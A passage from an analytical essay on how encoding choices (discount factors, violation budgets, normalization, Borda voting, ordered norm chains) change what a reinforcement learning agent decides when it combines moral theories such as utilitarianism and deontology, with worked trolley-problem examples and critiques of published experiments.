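If a machine runs indefinitely, adding up its scores may not work. Suppose each harm scores −1, and one policy harms someone at every step while another harms someone at every tenth step. Both totals are minus infinity, so they don't show that the second policy is better. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are −100 and about −10.5.

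Ecoffet and Lehman note that different theories may imply different discount factors. They used a factor of 1 throughout because their episodes are short, so their experiments don't test the effect of giving theories different factors.

### When the preference reverses

Suppose a machine can act now, which harms one person immediately, or do nothing, in which case five people come to harm T steps later. If utilitarianism has a discount factor of γ, it scores acting −1 and doing nothing −5γᵀ. It therefore favours acting only while

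5γᵀ > 1

With γ = 0.99, the left side falls from 1.001 at T = 160 to 0.991 at T = 161, so the preference reverses at 161 steps. With γ = 0.9, it reverses at 16 steps. A deontology that scores acting −1 and doing nothing 0 forbids acting whatever the value of T, so the two theories agree from the reversal onwards.

The table shows the credence in utilitarianism above which MEC makes the machine act.

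| Steps until the five people come to harm | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.23 | Never acts |
| 100 | 0.55 | Never acts |
| 160 | 0.999 | Never acts |
| 161 | Never acts | Never acts |

Under variance voting, the machine needs a credence above 0.50 to act until the reversal, after which it never acts. Normalization can't undo the reversal because the scores it rescales already include the discount.

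If all the harms a theory counts are the same number of steps ahead, discounting multiplies all its scores by the same number. This rescaling affects MEC but not the narrow version of variance voting. When some harms come sooner than others, discounting can also change the theory's scores relative to one another.

With three options, discounting can change the machine's choice before it changes any theory's ranking. Suppose that, in the double grid with five people on the main track, equal credences and Ecoffet and Lehman's deontological scores, pushing and switching harm people immediately but the trolley takes T steps to reach the five. The utilitarian scores are −1 for pushing, −2 for switching and −5γᵀ for doing nothing. With γ = 0.99, variance voting selects switching up to T = 75 and doing nothing from T = 76, although utilitarianism ranks doing nothing last until T = 92. By T = 86,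 the discounted utilitarian scores are (−1, −2, −2.11), almost the same as those produced by counting years of life in the earlier demonstration of three verdicts.

The discount applies per step, so its effect in real time depends on how often the machine acts. With γ = 0.99, the reversal in the two-option case comes at 161 days if the machine acts once a day, and at about 16 seconds if it acts ten times a second. An engineer who speeds up a car's control loop from one decision per second to ten would have to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.999 to keep the same trade-off between present and future harms.

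The result also depends on the shape of the discount. Ecoffet and Lehman mention two alternatives, hyperbolic discounting and an average-reward framework, and expect them to have different ethical implications. One hyperbolic formula gives a harm T steps away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01T). The weight for the next step is about 0.99, as before, but the preference now reverses only after 400 steps. An agent that maximizes its average reward per step gives a harm the same weight however far off it is. In an endless run, though, the weight of any single harm is zero, because the harm is averaged over infinitely many steps.

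A utilitarian who counts everyone's wellbeing equally has no obvious reason to care less about people because their injuries come at step 161. A better justification for discounting treats the discount factor γ as a forecast. If there is a 1% chance at each step that something else stops the trolley, then 5 × 0.99ᵀ is the expected number of people harmed, and a utilitarian should use it. But the designer can then check γ against data, and the forecast should be the same for every theory the machine uses, so this justification doesn't support giving each theory its own discount factor.

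### Whether a later violation counts for less

In the example above, the deontological violation happens immediately, so discounting doesn't affect it. Suppose instead that a care robot has promised to visit six patients. If it skips the first visit to recharge, it can keep its other five promises. If it makes the first visit, its battery will run out and it will break the other five promises T steps later. Both options have the same causal scope, since every broken promise is the robot's own. With a penalty of 1 per broken promise, skipping the first visit scores −1 under deontology, and making the visit scores −5γᵀ.

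| Deontology's discount factor | When deontology favours breaking one promise now |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Always |
| 0.99 | If the other five breaches are at most 160 steps away |
| 0.9 | If they are at most 15 steps away |
| 0 | Never |

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may break a constraint to minimize her own violations. Most deontologists agree that an agent may not kill one person to stop someone else from killing five. A common explanation is that the rule against killing gives each agent a reason not to kill, rather than a reason to minimize killings in general. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (Johnson 2019) points out that this explanation doesn't settle whether an agent may kill one person to prevent *herself* from killing five. It argues that she may not, and that constraints are relative to times as well as to agents. *Constraints You and Your Victims* (Steuwer)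 also denies that agents may break constraints to minimize their own violations, but bases the constraint on the relation between the agent and the people she would harm.

Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, defends the opposite view. He argues that an agent has a duty to violate some rights now if that is the only way to avoid violating a larger number of equally stringent rights later, and that this duty follows from widely accepted requirements of consistent choice.

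A designer can represent Cote's duty with a discount factor of 1 and something close to Johnson's position with a factor of 0. The usual factors, such as 0.9 and 0.99, fit neither view because they make the answer depend on how far in the future the five violations are, which is irrelevant under both views.

With a factor of 0, however, a machine can set a trap without penalty if the designer enters the penalty when someone comes to harm, because the harm comes at a later step. With a factor of 0.9, a delay of 22 steps removes 90% of the penalty. The designer can avoid this by entering the penalty when the machine acts, but must then predict the harm. Even then, a theory with a factor of 0 assigns no penalty to making a promise that the robot will have to break.

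Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, distinguishes two ways of building a constraint into a moral theory. A *side-constraint* restricts what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of committing fewer violations. On the *teleological* approach, each agent has the goal of minimizing its own violations, which takes priority over minimizing violations by everyone but can give way to other legitimate goals. Portmore defends the teleological approach. This approach is much easier to encode, since a penalty added to other scores works like a goal that the agent can trade off against others. He links side-constraints to Kant's idea that people have a dignity "above all price", which a finite penalty can't capture because large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh it.

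Many deontologists don't specify whether their constraints are relative to a moment or neutral between moments. Hammerton (2017) draws this distinction in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* and argues that deontologists face a trilemma once they have to choose. Their theory either is a version of consequentialism with different aims for different agents, fails to single out an action where common sense requires it to, or includes a counterintuitive principle against adding up harms. Hammerton takes this as a reason to prefer the consequentialist version. A deontologist may disagree, but a designer who enters any discount factor for deontology takes a position on a question the theory may leave open.

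### Theories with different discount factors

Combining utilitarianism and deontology creates a further problem if utilitarianism has a discount factor near 1 and deontology has a much lower one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

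| Plan | Total value |
| --- | --- |
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But the agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it again decides to play once and work afterwards. It ends up playing forever, the worst plan in the table. Variance voting doesn't prevent this, because play wins the vote at every step if it has slightly more credence than work.

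Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that the individual objectives and the combined preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are consistent over time, meaning that what the agent prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow. He also assumes two technical conditions, and that the combined preferences rank two prospects equally whenever every objective does. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no combination with fixed weights meets all these requirements. If the factors are equal, a combination with fixed weights can meet them.

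His solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one round of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned. The agent only has to store one extra number per objective.

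This works well for work and play, but it causes a problem when the objectives are moral theories. Suppose that utilitarianism has a factor of 0.99, deontology has a factor of 0.9, and each has a credence of 0.5. The two theories have equal weight only at the first step. After 50 steps, deontology has less than 1% of the weight of utilitarianism, even though the designer is no less confident in it. This conflicts with the ideal that influence should be proportional to credence.

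Pitis himself warns that, with consistency over time, the preferences at the first step determine everything that follows. He proposes a compromise called "historical discounting", which moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values at every step. In the example of work and play, this still gives the best plan if the memory of past weights is strong enough. The designer has to choose the strength of that memory, and the machine is then only approximately consistent. Pitis also asks whether there is an objective time preference that all objectives should share. A forecast of whether harms will happen would be one candidate, but it couldn't represent a deontologist's view that only the present act counts.

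### Totals, caps and budgets

Even without discounting, a designer has to decide how repeated violations add up. For example, one policy might break a rule once in every episode, while another breaks it ten times in one episode out of ten and never in the rest. Both average one violation per episode, but their average scores depend on how the designer scores an episode with v violations.

| Score for an episode | Once in every episode | Ten times in one episode out of ten | Better policy |
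| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −v | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| −1 if v is at least 1 | −1 | −0.1 | Ten times in one |
| −1 if v is at least 2 | 0 | −0.1 | Once in every |

The total (−v) suits a theory in which every victim matters equally. The cap in the middle row suits a rule that is either broken or kept, such as a vow. The budget in the last row allows one lapse per episode. The cap and the budget rank the two policies in opposite orders.

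A penalty that depends only on the machine's present situation and action can represent the total but not the other two. Under those, whether a violation is penalized depends on how many came before it, so the machine has to keep count of violations. The designer also has to score each episode before taking the average, because both policies average one violation per episode and can't be told apart once the counts are averaged.

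### Per-episode counting in Craftax

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tests this choice in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. The experiments weigh one ethical rule at a time against the game score and don't combine moral theories, so they are evidence about how to count violations of a rule, not how an aggregation rule behaves.

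The study has three dilemmas. In *No Killing*, killing a cow, bat or snail is a violation, although it is an easy way to get food. In *Sustainability*, each unit of wood beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation. In *Proportional Force*, it is a violation to kill a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away. Singh and colleagues compared four training methods:

- a fixed penalty of 10 per violation, in versions that end the episode at the first violation, end it at the fourth, or let it continue
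- a weighted sum of game score and penalties, with five different weights on the penalties
- a penalty that adjusts during training until the average number of violations per episode is within a limit (the "Lagrangian" method)
- a per-episode budget, which cancels the agent's game score if it exceeds the permitted number of violations

They trained every setup with three random seeds, for 183 runs in total. The final tests used no penalties and counted every violation.

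To see how the budget differs from the weighted sum, suppose an episode has a game score of 35, the budget allows one violation, and the penalty weight is 0.1, so each violation lowers the weighted sum by 1.

| Violations in the episode | Weighted sum | Per-episode budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 34 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 33 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 32 | −3 |

Both methods give the first violation about the same penalty. On *No Killing*, a kill was worth about 2.5 points of game score, so the gain from one kill outweighs the penalty under either method, but the gain from a second outweighs it only under the weighted sum.

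All four methods achieved about the same trade-off between average game score and average violations. They differed in their worst episodes. The next table compares three agents on *No Killing*, each tested on about 2,400 episodes.

| Agent | Game score | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
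| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues seem wrong to say that the weighted-sum agent's higher game score makes the comparison generous to that agent. On *No Killing*, agents score more by killing more, and this agent committed violations at nearly twice the rate of the others. Some of the gap between 1.04 and 2.20 therefore reflects more killing overall, rather than the same amount of killing concentrated in fewer episodes. The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is fairer, since the two have almost equal game scores and violation rates, but the difference there is only 0.10.

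The researchers tested whether the budget agent did better because it could see its running totals. They gave the same information to an agent trained on a weighted sum, and the information alone made little difference. That agent's worst tenth averaged 1.12 violations at a game score of 32.5, compared with 1.18 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar score.

The evidence from the other dilemmas is weaker. On *Sustainability*, the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations for the budget agent and 3.73 for a Lagrangian agent with a similar game score. However, training collapsed in one run, and the agents had little incentive to use their budgets. *Proportional Force* was barely a test, because even an agent without a penalty hardly ever attacked from a distance.

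The study also varied the discount factor. Most runs used 0.99, although the method for training the budget agent is exact only with a factor of 1. On *No Killing*, switching between 0.99 and 1 changed the game score by about 3 points, with similar compliance. That is about half the points an agent lost when it stopped killing almost entirely. On *Sustainability*, the effect went the other way. The factor applied to both the game score and the violations, so these runs don't show the effect of discounting only the ethical rule.

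Singh and colleagues argue for counting per episode because sparing a creature in one episode doesn't bring back a creature killed in another. This is true, but it doesn't show that ten deaths in one episode are worse than one death in each of ten episodes. A utilitarian who counts creatures would compare the averages and find no reason to prefer the budget agent to the Lagrangian one. Sparing a creature later in the same episode doesn't undo a killing either, yet the budget allows one killing in every episode, and the agent killed something in about half of the episodes.

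A designer who wants a budget has to decide how large it is and how often it renews. When the researchers raised the budget from one killing to two and then four, the average number of killings in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10, while the game score didn't improve. A Craftax episode ends when the agent dies or runs out of time, but a care robot has no such endpoint, so its designer has to choose the period each budget covers. A budget of one broken promise per day allows seven times as many as a budget of one per week.

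## What sensitivity tests in reinforcement learning show

A designer can find out how much an encoding matters by training agents on several encodings of the same theories and comparing the agents' behavior, but most published experiments varied something other than the encoding.

### What the gridworld experiments varied

Ecoffet and Lehman present their results as maps of the agent's choices. Each map covers 300 credences and 300 values of X between 1 and 10, where X is the number of people on the main track. The trained agent plays one episode for each of the 90,000 combinations. It receives the credences and X as inputs, so one training run is enough for a whole map.

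The maps show in detail how the choice depends on credence and stakes, but little about how it depends on encoding, because the scoring stays the same across a map. Raising X changes the utilitarian score for doing nothing, but only because more people are in danger. Numerically, lowering X resembles giving the same danger a milder score, so the maps come close to testing a re-encoding of utilitarianism. The match is imperfect because the algorithm divides by a variance averaged over all values of X, and a real re-encoding would change that variance too. The maps include no comparable variation for deontology.

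Ecoffet and Lehman also varied the voting rule, the cost of votes, the number of trolley problems in an episode, what the voting agents knew about their opponents, and the learning algorithm. In the guard grid, changing the learning algorithm changed the agent's behaviour even though the scores stayed the same. Under standard Q-learning, the agent often made the pointless choice of lying to the guard and then not pushing the large man. Q-learning estimates an action's value for a theory as if that theory will also choose the next action. Utilitarianism therefore voted strongly for the lie, on the assumption that the push would follow, and then lost the second vote. The algorithm Ecoffet and Lehman recommend bases its estimates on what the compromise policy will do next, and the agent almost never made this mistake under it.

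The agent was tested on only one re-encoding of a theory, the tenfold deontological penalty, which is just a change of unit. No test changed the ratio between two penalties, the causal scope or the discount factor.

Small effects would also have been hard to detect in these experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, on the grounds that their plots are qualitative. They drew 20 maps per run, one after every 500,000 steps of training. In some runs the choices never settled, and for those they published the map that best represented the equilibrium "according to a subjective assessment". Most of the instability occurred in Nash voting. Variance voting was unstable only in the guard grid, where it oscillated around an equilibrium, so its results are more reliable. Still, if two encodings had produced slightly different maps, a single run of each couldn't have shown whether the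 encoding or chance caused the difference.

### The compromise under other penalties

Some of the missing tests can be done by hand. One of Ecoffet and Lehman's main findings is that variance voting often chooses the compromise in the double grid. At equal credences, as calculated earlier, this requires the penalty for pushing to be more than (X − 1)/(X − 2) times the penalty for switching. This threshold is at most 2 when X, the number of people, is a whole number from 3 to 10, so the published ratio of 4 is always high enough.

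The same condition applies at any credence, not just when the theories have equal credence. If the ratio is too low, switching never wins. If it is high enough, switching wins over a range of credences in utilitarianism:

| People on the main track | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 32% to 59% | Never wins outright |
| 5 | 25% to 75% | 41% to 68% |
| 10 | 23% to 88% | 38% to 83% |

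Ecoffet and Lehman also observed that the agent favours switching more as the stakes rise. The table shows the same pattern, which still holds when the ratio is halved. The finding is therefore fairly robust, since it holds for any deontology on which pushing is clearly worse than switching, say more than twice as bad.

### The doomsday action

The doomsday result is much more fragile. Ecoffet and Lehman found that adding the doomsday action, which neither theory favours, changed the outcome of variance voting from switching to doing nothing in many cases.

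Suppose there are five people on the main track and the agent makes a single decision. Without the doomsday action, the agent has only two options, so it switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.50. The next table shows the normalized scores when doomsday is available. It includes a version in which doomsday's score under deontology is −300, the same as under utilitarianism, instead of the published −10.

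| Encoding | Standard deviation | Switch | Nothing | Doomsday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism (−1, −5, −300) | 140.0 | 0.721 | 0.693 | −1.414 |
| Deontology (−1, 0, −10) | 4.50 | 0.593 | 0.815 | −1.408 |
| Deontology (−1, 0, −300) | 141.2 | 0.704 | 0.711 | −1.414 |

Utilitarianism prefers switching to doing nothing by 4/140.0, or 0.0286. With the published score of −10, deontology prefers doing nothing by 1/4.50, or 0.2224. If c is the credence in utilitarianism, the agent switches when

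0.0286c > 0.2224(1 − c)

which means that c has to be above 0.2224/(0.2224 + 0.0286), or 0.89. If deontology scores doomsday −300, its preference for doing nothing shrinks to 1/141.2, or 0.0071. The agent then switches when c is above 0.0071/(0.0071 + 0.0286), or 0.20.

The same unwanted action can therefore make switching much harder or much easier, depending on its deontological score:

| Deontological score for doomsday | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch |
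| --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.89 |
| −30 | 0.72 |
| −75 | 0.50 |
| −300 | 0.20 |

In both theories, most of the fixed spread separates doomsday from the other options. The choice between switching and doing nothing depends on the share of each theory's spread that remains for it. On utilitarianism, the gap between those two options is 4 out of a range of 299. On deontology, it is 1 out of 10 with the published score, and the two shares are equal when deontology scores doomsday −74.75. With a score of −300, the two theories have almost the same standard deviation, so variance voting behaves like MEC with the original units, under which the agent also switches above 0.20. In effect, the designer is using doomsday to align the two scales.

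These figures are hand calculations, not readings from the published maps. Ecoffet and Lehman's setup differs from the calculations in two ways, but neither seems to matter much here. Their agent chooses among four moves at every step, and their algorithm averages the variance over many states. If one move leads to switching, one to doomsday and two to doing nothing, the thresholds are 0.88 and 0.20. Averaging the variance over values of X spread evenly between 1 and 10 instead raises the threshold without doomsday to 0.57, but leaves the other two at 0.89 and 0.20.

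Ecoffet and Lehman don't explain why deontology scores doomsday −10. The penalty looks too small, because it implies that diverting the trolley towards one person is exactly as bad as taking a 10% chance of triggering doomsday. If utilitarianism's score of −300 means that doomsday harms 300 people, few deontologists would accept this comparison, since their theory is especially opposed to harm that the agent causes. If deontology also scored doomsday −300, diverting the trolley would be as bad as taking a 1 in 300 chance of triggering doomsday. That seems more plausible, though it treats harm to 300 people as exactly 300 times as bad as harm to one.

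Part of the finding survives, since an option that no theory favours can affect variance voting's choice between two others, and no encoding of doomsday can rule this out in general. But the direction of the effect depends on a score that nobody has defended. For scores between about −33 and −299, it also depends on how many people are on the main track. A designer could delete doomsday from the options, since both theories reject it, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favours doomsday, even with a small credence, would force the designer to put it back.

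### Moral rewards and task rewards

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for calculating how heavily a moral reward has to count against the reward for a task. The agent maximizes its task reward plus its moral reward multiplied by an *ethical weight*, and the algorithm finds the smallest weight that always makes moral behaviour the best policy.

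Their example is an agent that finds rubbish blocking its way to work. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Arriving earns a task reward of 20, and every other step costs 1. Hitting the other agent has a moral reward of −1, and using the bin has a moral reward of 1. The algorithm first finds every policy that is best for some positive weight. There are three:

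| Policy | Task value | Moral value | Best when the weight is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | Below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

It then compares the two policies with the highest moral values. Always using the bin is better than merely avoiding a hit when

0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

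so w has to be greater than 0.84/0.12, or 7. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent with a weight just above 7, it learned to use the bin.

The algorithm corrects for the unit of the moral reward. If the designer halved both moral rewards, the required weight would double to 14 and the agent would behave the same way. The algorithm doesn't correct for other encoding decisions. If using the bin earned no moral reward, no weight would make the agent always use it, because avoiding a hit would then earn just as much moral reward and be better for the task.

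Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, applied the algorithm to a delivery robot. The robot has to cross a bridge without pushing people into the water and has to rescue anyone who falls in. Her main subject is a robot that follows ranked moral reasons, but she compares it with one trained on weighted rewards. The moral rewards were the same on every map, yet the required weight varied:

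| Map | Required weight |
| --- | --- |
| Main map, from one starting position | 0.53 |
| Main map, from every position | 3.56 |
| Two bridges, dangerous spot on the lower shore | 1.95 |
| The same, with the spot moved to the right-hand bridge | 2.2 |
| Two bridges, a person blocking the left-hand one | 1.95 |
| The same, with the person moved to the right-hand bridge | 2.49 |

The weight of 3.56 comes from a position right next to the delivery point, where the robot has to turn back to save someone. The moral reward must therefore outweigh a task reward only one step away. Moving a person from one bridge to the other raised the required weight by 28%, although this makes no obvious moral difference.

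Dargasz also tested what happens when the map changes after training. With a weight of 1.95, the robot rescued all 877 people who fell in at the dangerous spot on the shore. After she moved the spot to the bridge, the same robot rescued only 61 of 791. A new robot, trained on the changed map with a weight of 2.2, rescued all 817.

She concludes that neither the old weight nor the old robot can be reused. The experiment supports her conclusion about the robot but doesn't test the one about the weight, because she never trained a robot on the changed map with a weight of 1.95. Two of her other results suggest that the weight wasn't the main problem. The robot that follows ranked reasons puts rescue ahead of delivery without any such weight, and it also did badly on the changed map, where it kept walking to the old spot and rescued 99 people out of 396. On the main map, a robot trained with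 a weight of 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum of 3.56, rescued all 874 people and pushed nobody. The minimum guarantees good behaviour from every position, including some that may rarely matter in tests, so a robot retrained on the changed map with a weight of 1.95 might have passed as well.

These studies show that the same moral rewards can need a different weight when the surroundings change. A designer who tunes a penalty on one map therefore can't assume it will have the same effect on another. This probably also applies to penalties that represent moral theories, since MEC adds weighted rewards too.

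The studies don't show how to combine theories, though. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that morality should always take priority over the task, so they know which behaviour the weight has to produce. With two moral theories, the designer is unsure which one should win, so there is no such target. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that some policy breaks no norm and earns the highest possible moral reward. The trolley grids have no such policy, because no option is best on both theories. The rewards also differ in meaning, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* calls it dubious to treat a reward for achievement as moral. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave several moral values to future work and suggest ranking them in advance.

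### A test that varies several encodings at once

A brief search found no published experiment that systematically re-encodes several moral theories and then combines them. The Craftax study compared several ways of counting violations, but for one rule at a time.

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three language models, without reinforcement learning, to judge actions by utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and combined the judgments with equal credences. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* describes two ways to encode a model's probability that an action is, say, wrong. If the probabilities for two actions are 0.8 and 0.6, a designer can treat the first action as worse, or can count both as equally wrong because both are above 0.5. The paper reports only one result for the combination, so it doesn't compare the two encodings. The combined system matched commonsense judgments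 in 82.3% of cases, compared with 77.1% for the best single model. Takeshita and colleagues didn't test moral dilemmas, where the theories are most likely to conflict.

A systematic test wouldn't be difficult to design:

1. Fix the facts of the case and the aggregation rule.
2. List the encodings that each theory's supporters could accept, with a reason for each, and leave out any that the theory rules out.
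3. Run every encoding of one theory with every encoding of the others, at several credences.
4. Report the share of combinations that lead to each choice, and the credences at which the choice changes.

The double grid is small enough to try this by hand. Suppose there are five people on the main track, the large man is 30, everyone else is 54, and all of them would otherwise live to 80. Utilitarianism can be encoded as deaths, years of life lost, or the loss in the square root of years lived. In deontology, pushing can be 1.5, 4 or 10 times as bad as switching, and each harm the agent allows can have a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.5. This gives three encodings of utilitarianism and nine of deontology, or 27 combinations. The table shows how many of them lead to each choice under variance voting.

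| Credence in utilitarianism | Nothing | Switch | Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 13 | 14 | 0 |
| 30% | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 24 | 3 |
| 90% | 0 | 18 | 9 |

At credences between about 48% and 57%, all 27 combinations lead to switching, so a designer doesn't have to choose among these encodings. At 10%, the combinations are almost evenly divided, so the choice matters a great deal.

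The test also shows which of the designer's choices affect what the machine does. At a credence of 90%, the machine pushes in all nine combinations that use deaths as the unit of welfare and in none of the others, so the designer should concentrate on choosing the unit. At 30%, the unit makes no difference, and the machine does nothing only if pushing is 1.5 times as bad as switching and the weight on allowed harms is 0 or 0.1.

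Varying the encodings together is important because a test that changes one number at a time can miss a change in what the machine does. Suppose the credence in utilitarianism is 10%, and the designer starts by counting deaths, with a ratio of 4 and no weight on allowed harms. The machine does nothing. It still does nothing if the designer either raises the ratio to 10 or counts years instead of deaths, but it switches if the designer makes both changes.

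The shares depend on which encodings are on the list, so they are not probabilities. If the designer added nine slight variations on counting deaths, the share of combinations that lead to pushing at 90% credence would rise, even though the moral question is the same. Omitting encodings also affects the shares. The list omits a ratio of 1.1, which would add nine combinations. Three of those lead to pushing at equal credences, so the middle row would no longer be unanimous. The designer therefore has to publish the list with the results so that other people can object to it. Padding the list has less effect on the credences at which the choice changes, because each one belongs to a particular combination.

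Testing a learning agent in this way would take more computing, but not an unreasonable amount. Each of Ecoffet and Lehman's training runs took less than 24 hours on a single processor, so five runs for each of the 27 combinations would take less than 135 processor-days. Repeating the runs would show how much of the variation is due to chance. A designer might also be able to train one agent for all the combinations by giving it the penalties as inputs, as Ecoffet and Lehman's agents receive the credences.

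Some combinations of moral theories never settle on a choice. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example with two theories of equal credence. The agent's first choice determines which states it visits next, and those states affect each theory's variance. When the agent chooses the action that Theory 2 prefers, Theory 1 has the lower variance (1,252 against 1,300), so its votes count for slightly more and the agent switches to the other action. Theory 2 then has the lower variance, and the agent switches back. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest an algorithm that could choose each action half of the time, but they didn't test it.

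## Methods meant to reduce dependence on encoding

Researchers have proposed several methods to help designers who can't defend one encoding over another avoid having to choose. Each method reduces the designer's discretion over the numbers, but leaves some of it in place or adds a new choice.

### Rankings without distances

Neither rescaling nor reshaping affects the Borda rule. An option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, so with three options and no ties the scores are always 2, 0 and −2.

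The cost is visible in a small example that Ecoffet and Lehman use for another purpose:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Theory 2 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

At equal credences, MEC and variance voting both choose B, which is nearly perfect on both theories. Under the Borda rule, all three options tie at 0, and they would still tie if both theories gave B a score of 1 instead of 99.

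The double grid has the same structure, since utilitarianism and deontology rank the options in opposite orders. If c is the credence in utilitarianism, pushing scores 4c − 2, switching scores 0 and doing nothing scores 2 − 4c. The machine pushes if c is above one half and does nothing if c is below it. At one half, the three options tie. Switching was a good compromise because of its distance from the worst option, but the Borda rule ignores distances, so switching can never win outright. Variance voting gives the same results if both theories put switching exactly halfway between their best and worst options. The Borda rule therefore amounts to one particular encoding, with equal steps between neighbouring options.

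The Borda rule solves the doomsday problem. Both theories rank the doomsday action last, so with or without it, the machine switches when the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.50, whatever score doomsday has. But other unwanted options still matter. Suppose the classic grid has five people on the main track, and the designer adds a second side track with two people on it. Both theories rank diverting the trolley towards two people below diverting it towards one, so neither gives a reason to choose the new track over the original side track. Yet the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching towards the one person falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Utilitarianism ranks the new option between switching and doing nothing, which widens its gap between them from 2 points to 4, while deontology's gap stays at 2. If the designer also adds tracks with three and four people, the required credence falls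 to 0.20. Under MEC the extra tracks would make no difference. A designer who uses the Borda rule doesn't have to choose penalties, but does have to decide which actions to list as separate options.

### Ordered rules

Another approach puts rules in order of priority instead of giving each one a penalty. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this with "Morality Chains", which rank moral norms from most to least important. The benchmark uses 98 trolley-style environments to test whether a learning agent respects such a ranking. A policy gets a score between 0 and 1 for its compliance with each norm.

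One of their environments matches the double grid with five people on the main track. A norm against personal harm forbids pushing, and a norm to minimize harm subtracts a fifth of a point for each expected death:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No personal harm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimize harm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The best option is to switch if the norm against personal harm comes first, and to push if minimizing harm comes first. The designer doesn't have to decide whether pushing is 1.1 or 4 times as bad as switching, but the order of the norms now determines the choice. Ecoffet and Lehman's deontology recommends doing nothing, which neither order does. To get that result, the designer would have to add a norm against causing any harm and put it first, so the choice of norms determines which ways of causing harm count against an option.

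Numbers come back as soon as there is risk. To score a policy, Rosen and colleagues turn the chain into a weighted sum. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight is

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in compliance that the designer considers significant. With two norms and β = 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1. Now suppose the machine can either do nothing or attempt a rescue that saves all five people but has a probability q of knocking a bystander into the trolley's path. Doing nothing gets 200 points before normalization, and the rescue gets

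200(1 − q) + 1 − q/5

The rescue scores higher if q is below about 0.5%, or below about 0.05% with β = 0.001. The designer has in effect chosen an acceptable risk of violating the top norm, and that choice is as hard to justify here as it was for absolute prohibitions.

The limit on acceptable risk to the bystander also depends on norms that have nothing to do with the case. Rosen and colleagues describe a "Dual-Process" chain with the same two norms at the top and four norms about animals and robots below them. With β = 0.01, the formula gives the top two norms weights of about 20.8 billion and 206 million, a ratio of 101 to 1 instead of 200 to 1. The acceptable risk therefore doubles to about 1%, even though the case involves no animal or robot. The designer can avoid this by dropping the irrelevant norms and recalculating the weights.

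Training also requires numerical values. In every scenario Rosen and colleagues report, the best-performing agent was the one trained on its task reward minus a weighted cost for violations. In the environment above, it scored 0.931 out of 1 on the Dual-Process chain, compared with 0.704 for an agent trained with a limit on the cost and 0.475 for one that acted at random. The ordered rules thus worked best after the researchers turned them back into penalties. The cost also counts some repeated violations only once. If an agent breaks the norm against personal harm twice in an episode, the second violation adds nothing under that norm, although any further deaths still count under the norm to minimize harm.

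The orders themselves are open to dispute. The "Utility" chain minimizes harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots, so harm to one human outweighs harm to any number of animals. Rosen and colleagues defend this order by citing psychological evidence that people take harm to humans more seriously and by claiming that human welfare is more complex. Both reasons support giving a human more weight than an animal, but neither supports strict priority, and a utilitarian who adds up welfare would reject it.

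Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a chain can't represent two norms of equal force. It also can't represent credences, so a designer who is 51% sure that the norm against personal harm should come first writes the same chain as one who is 99% sure.

### Comparing arguments

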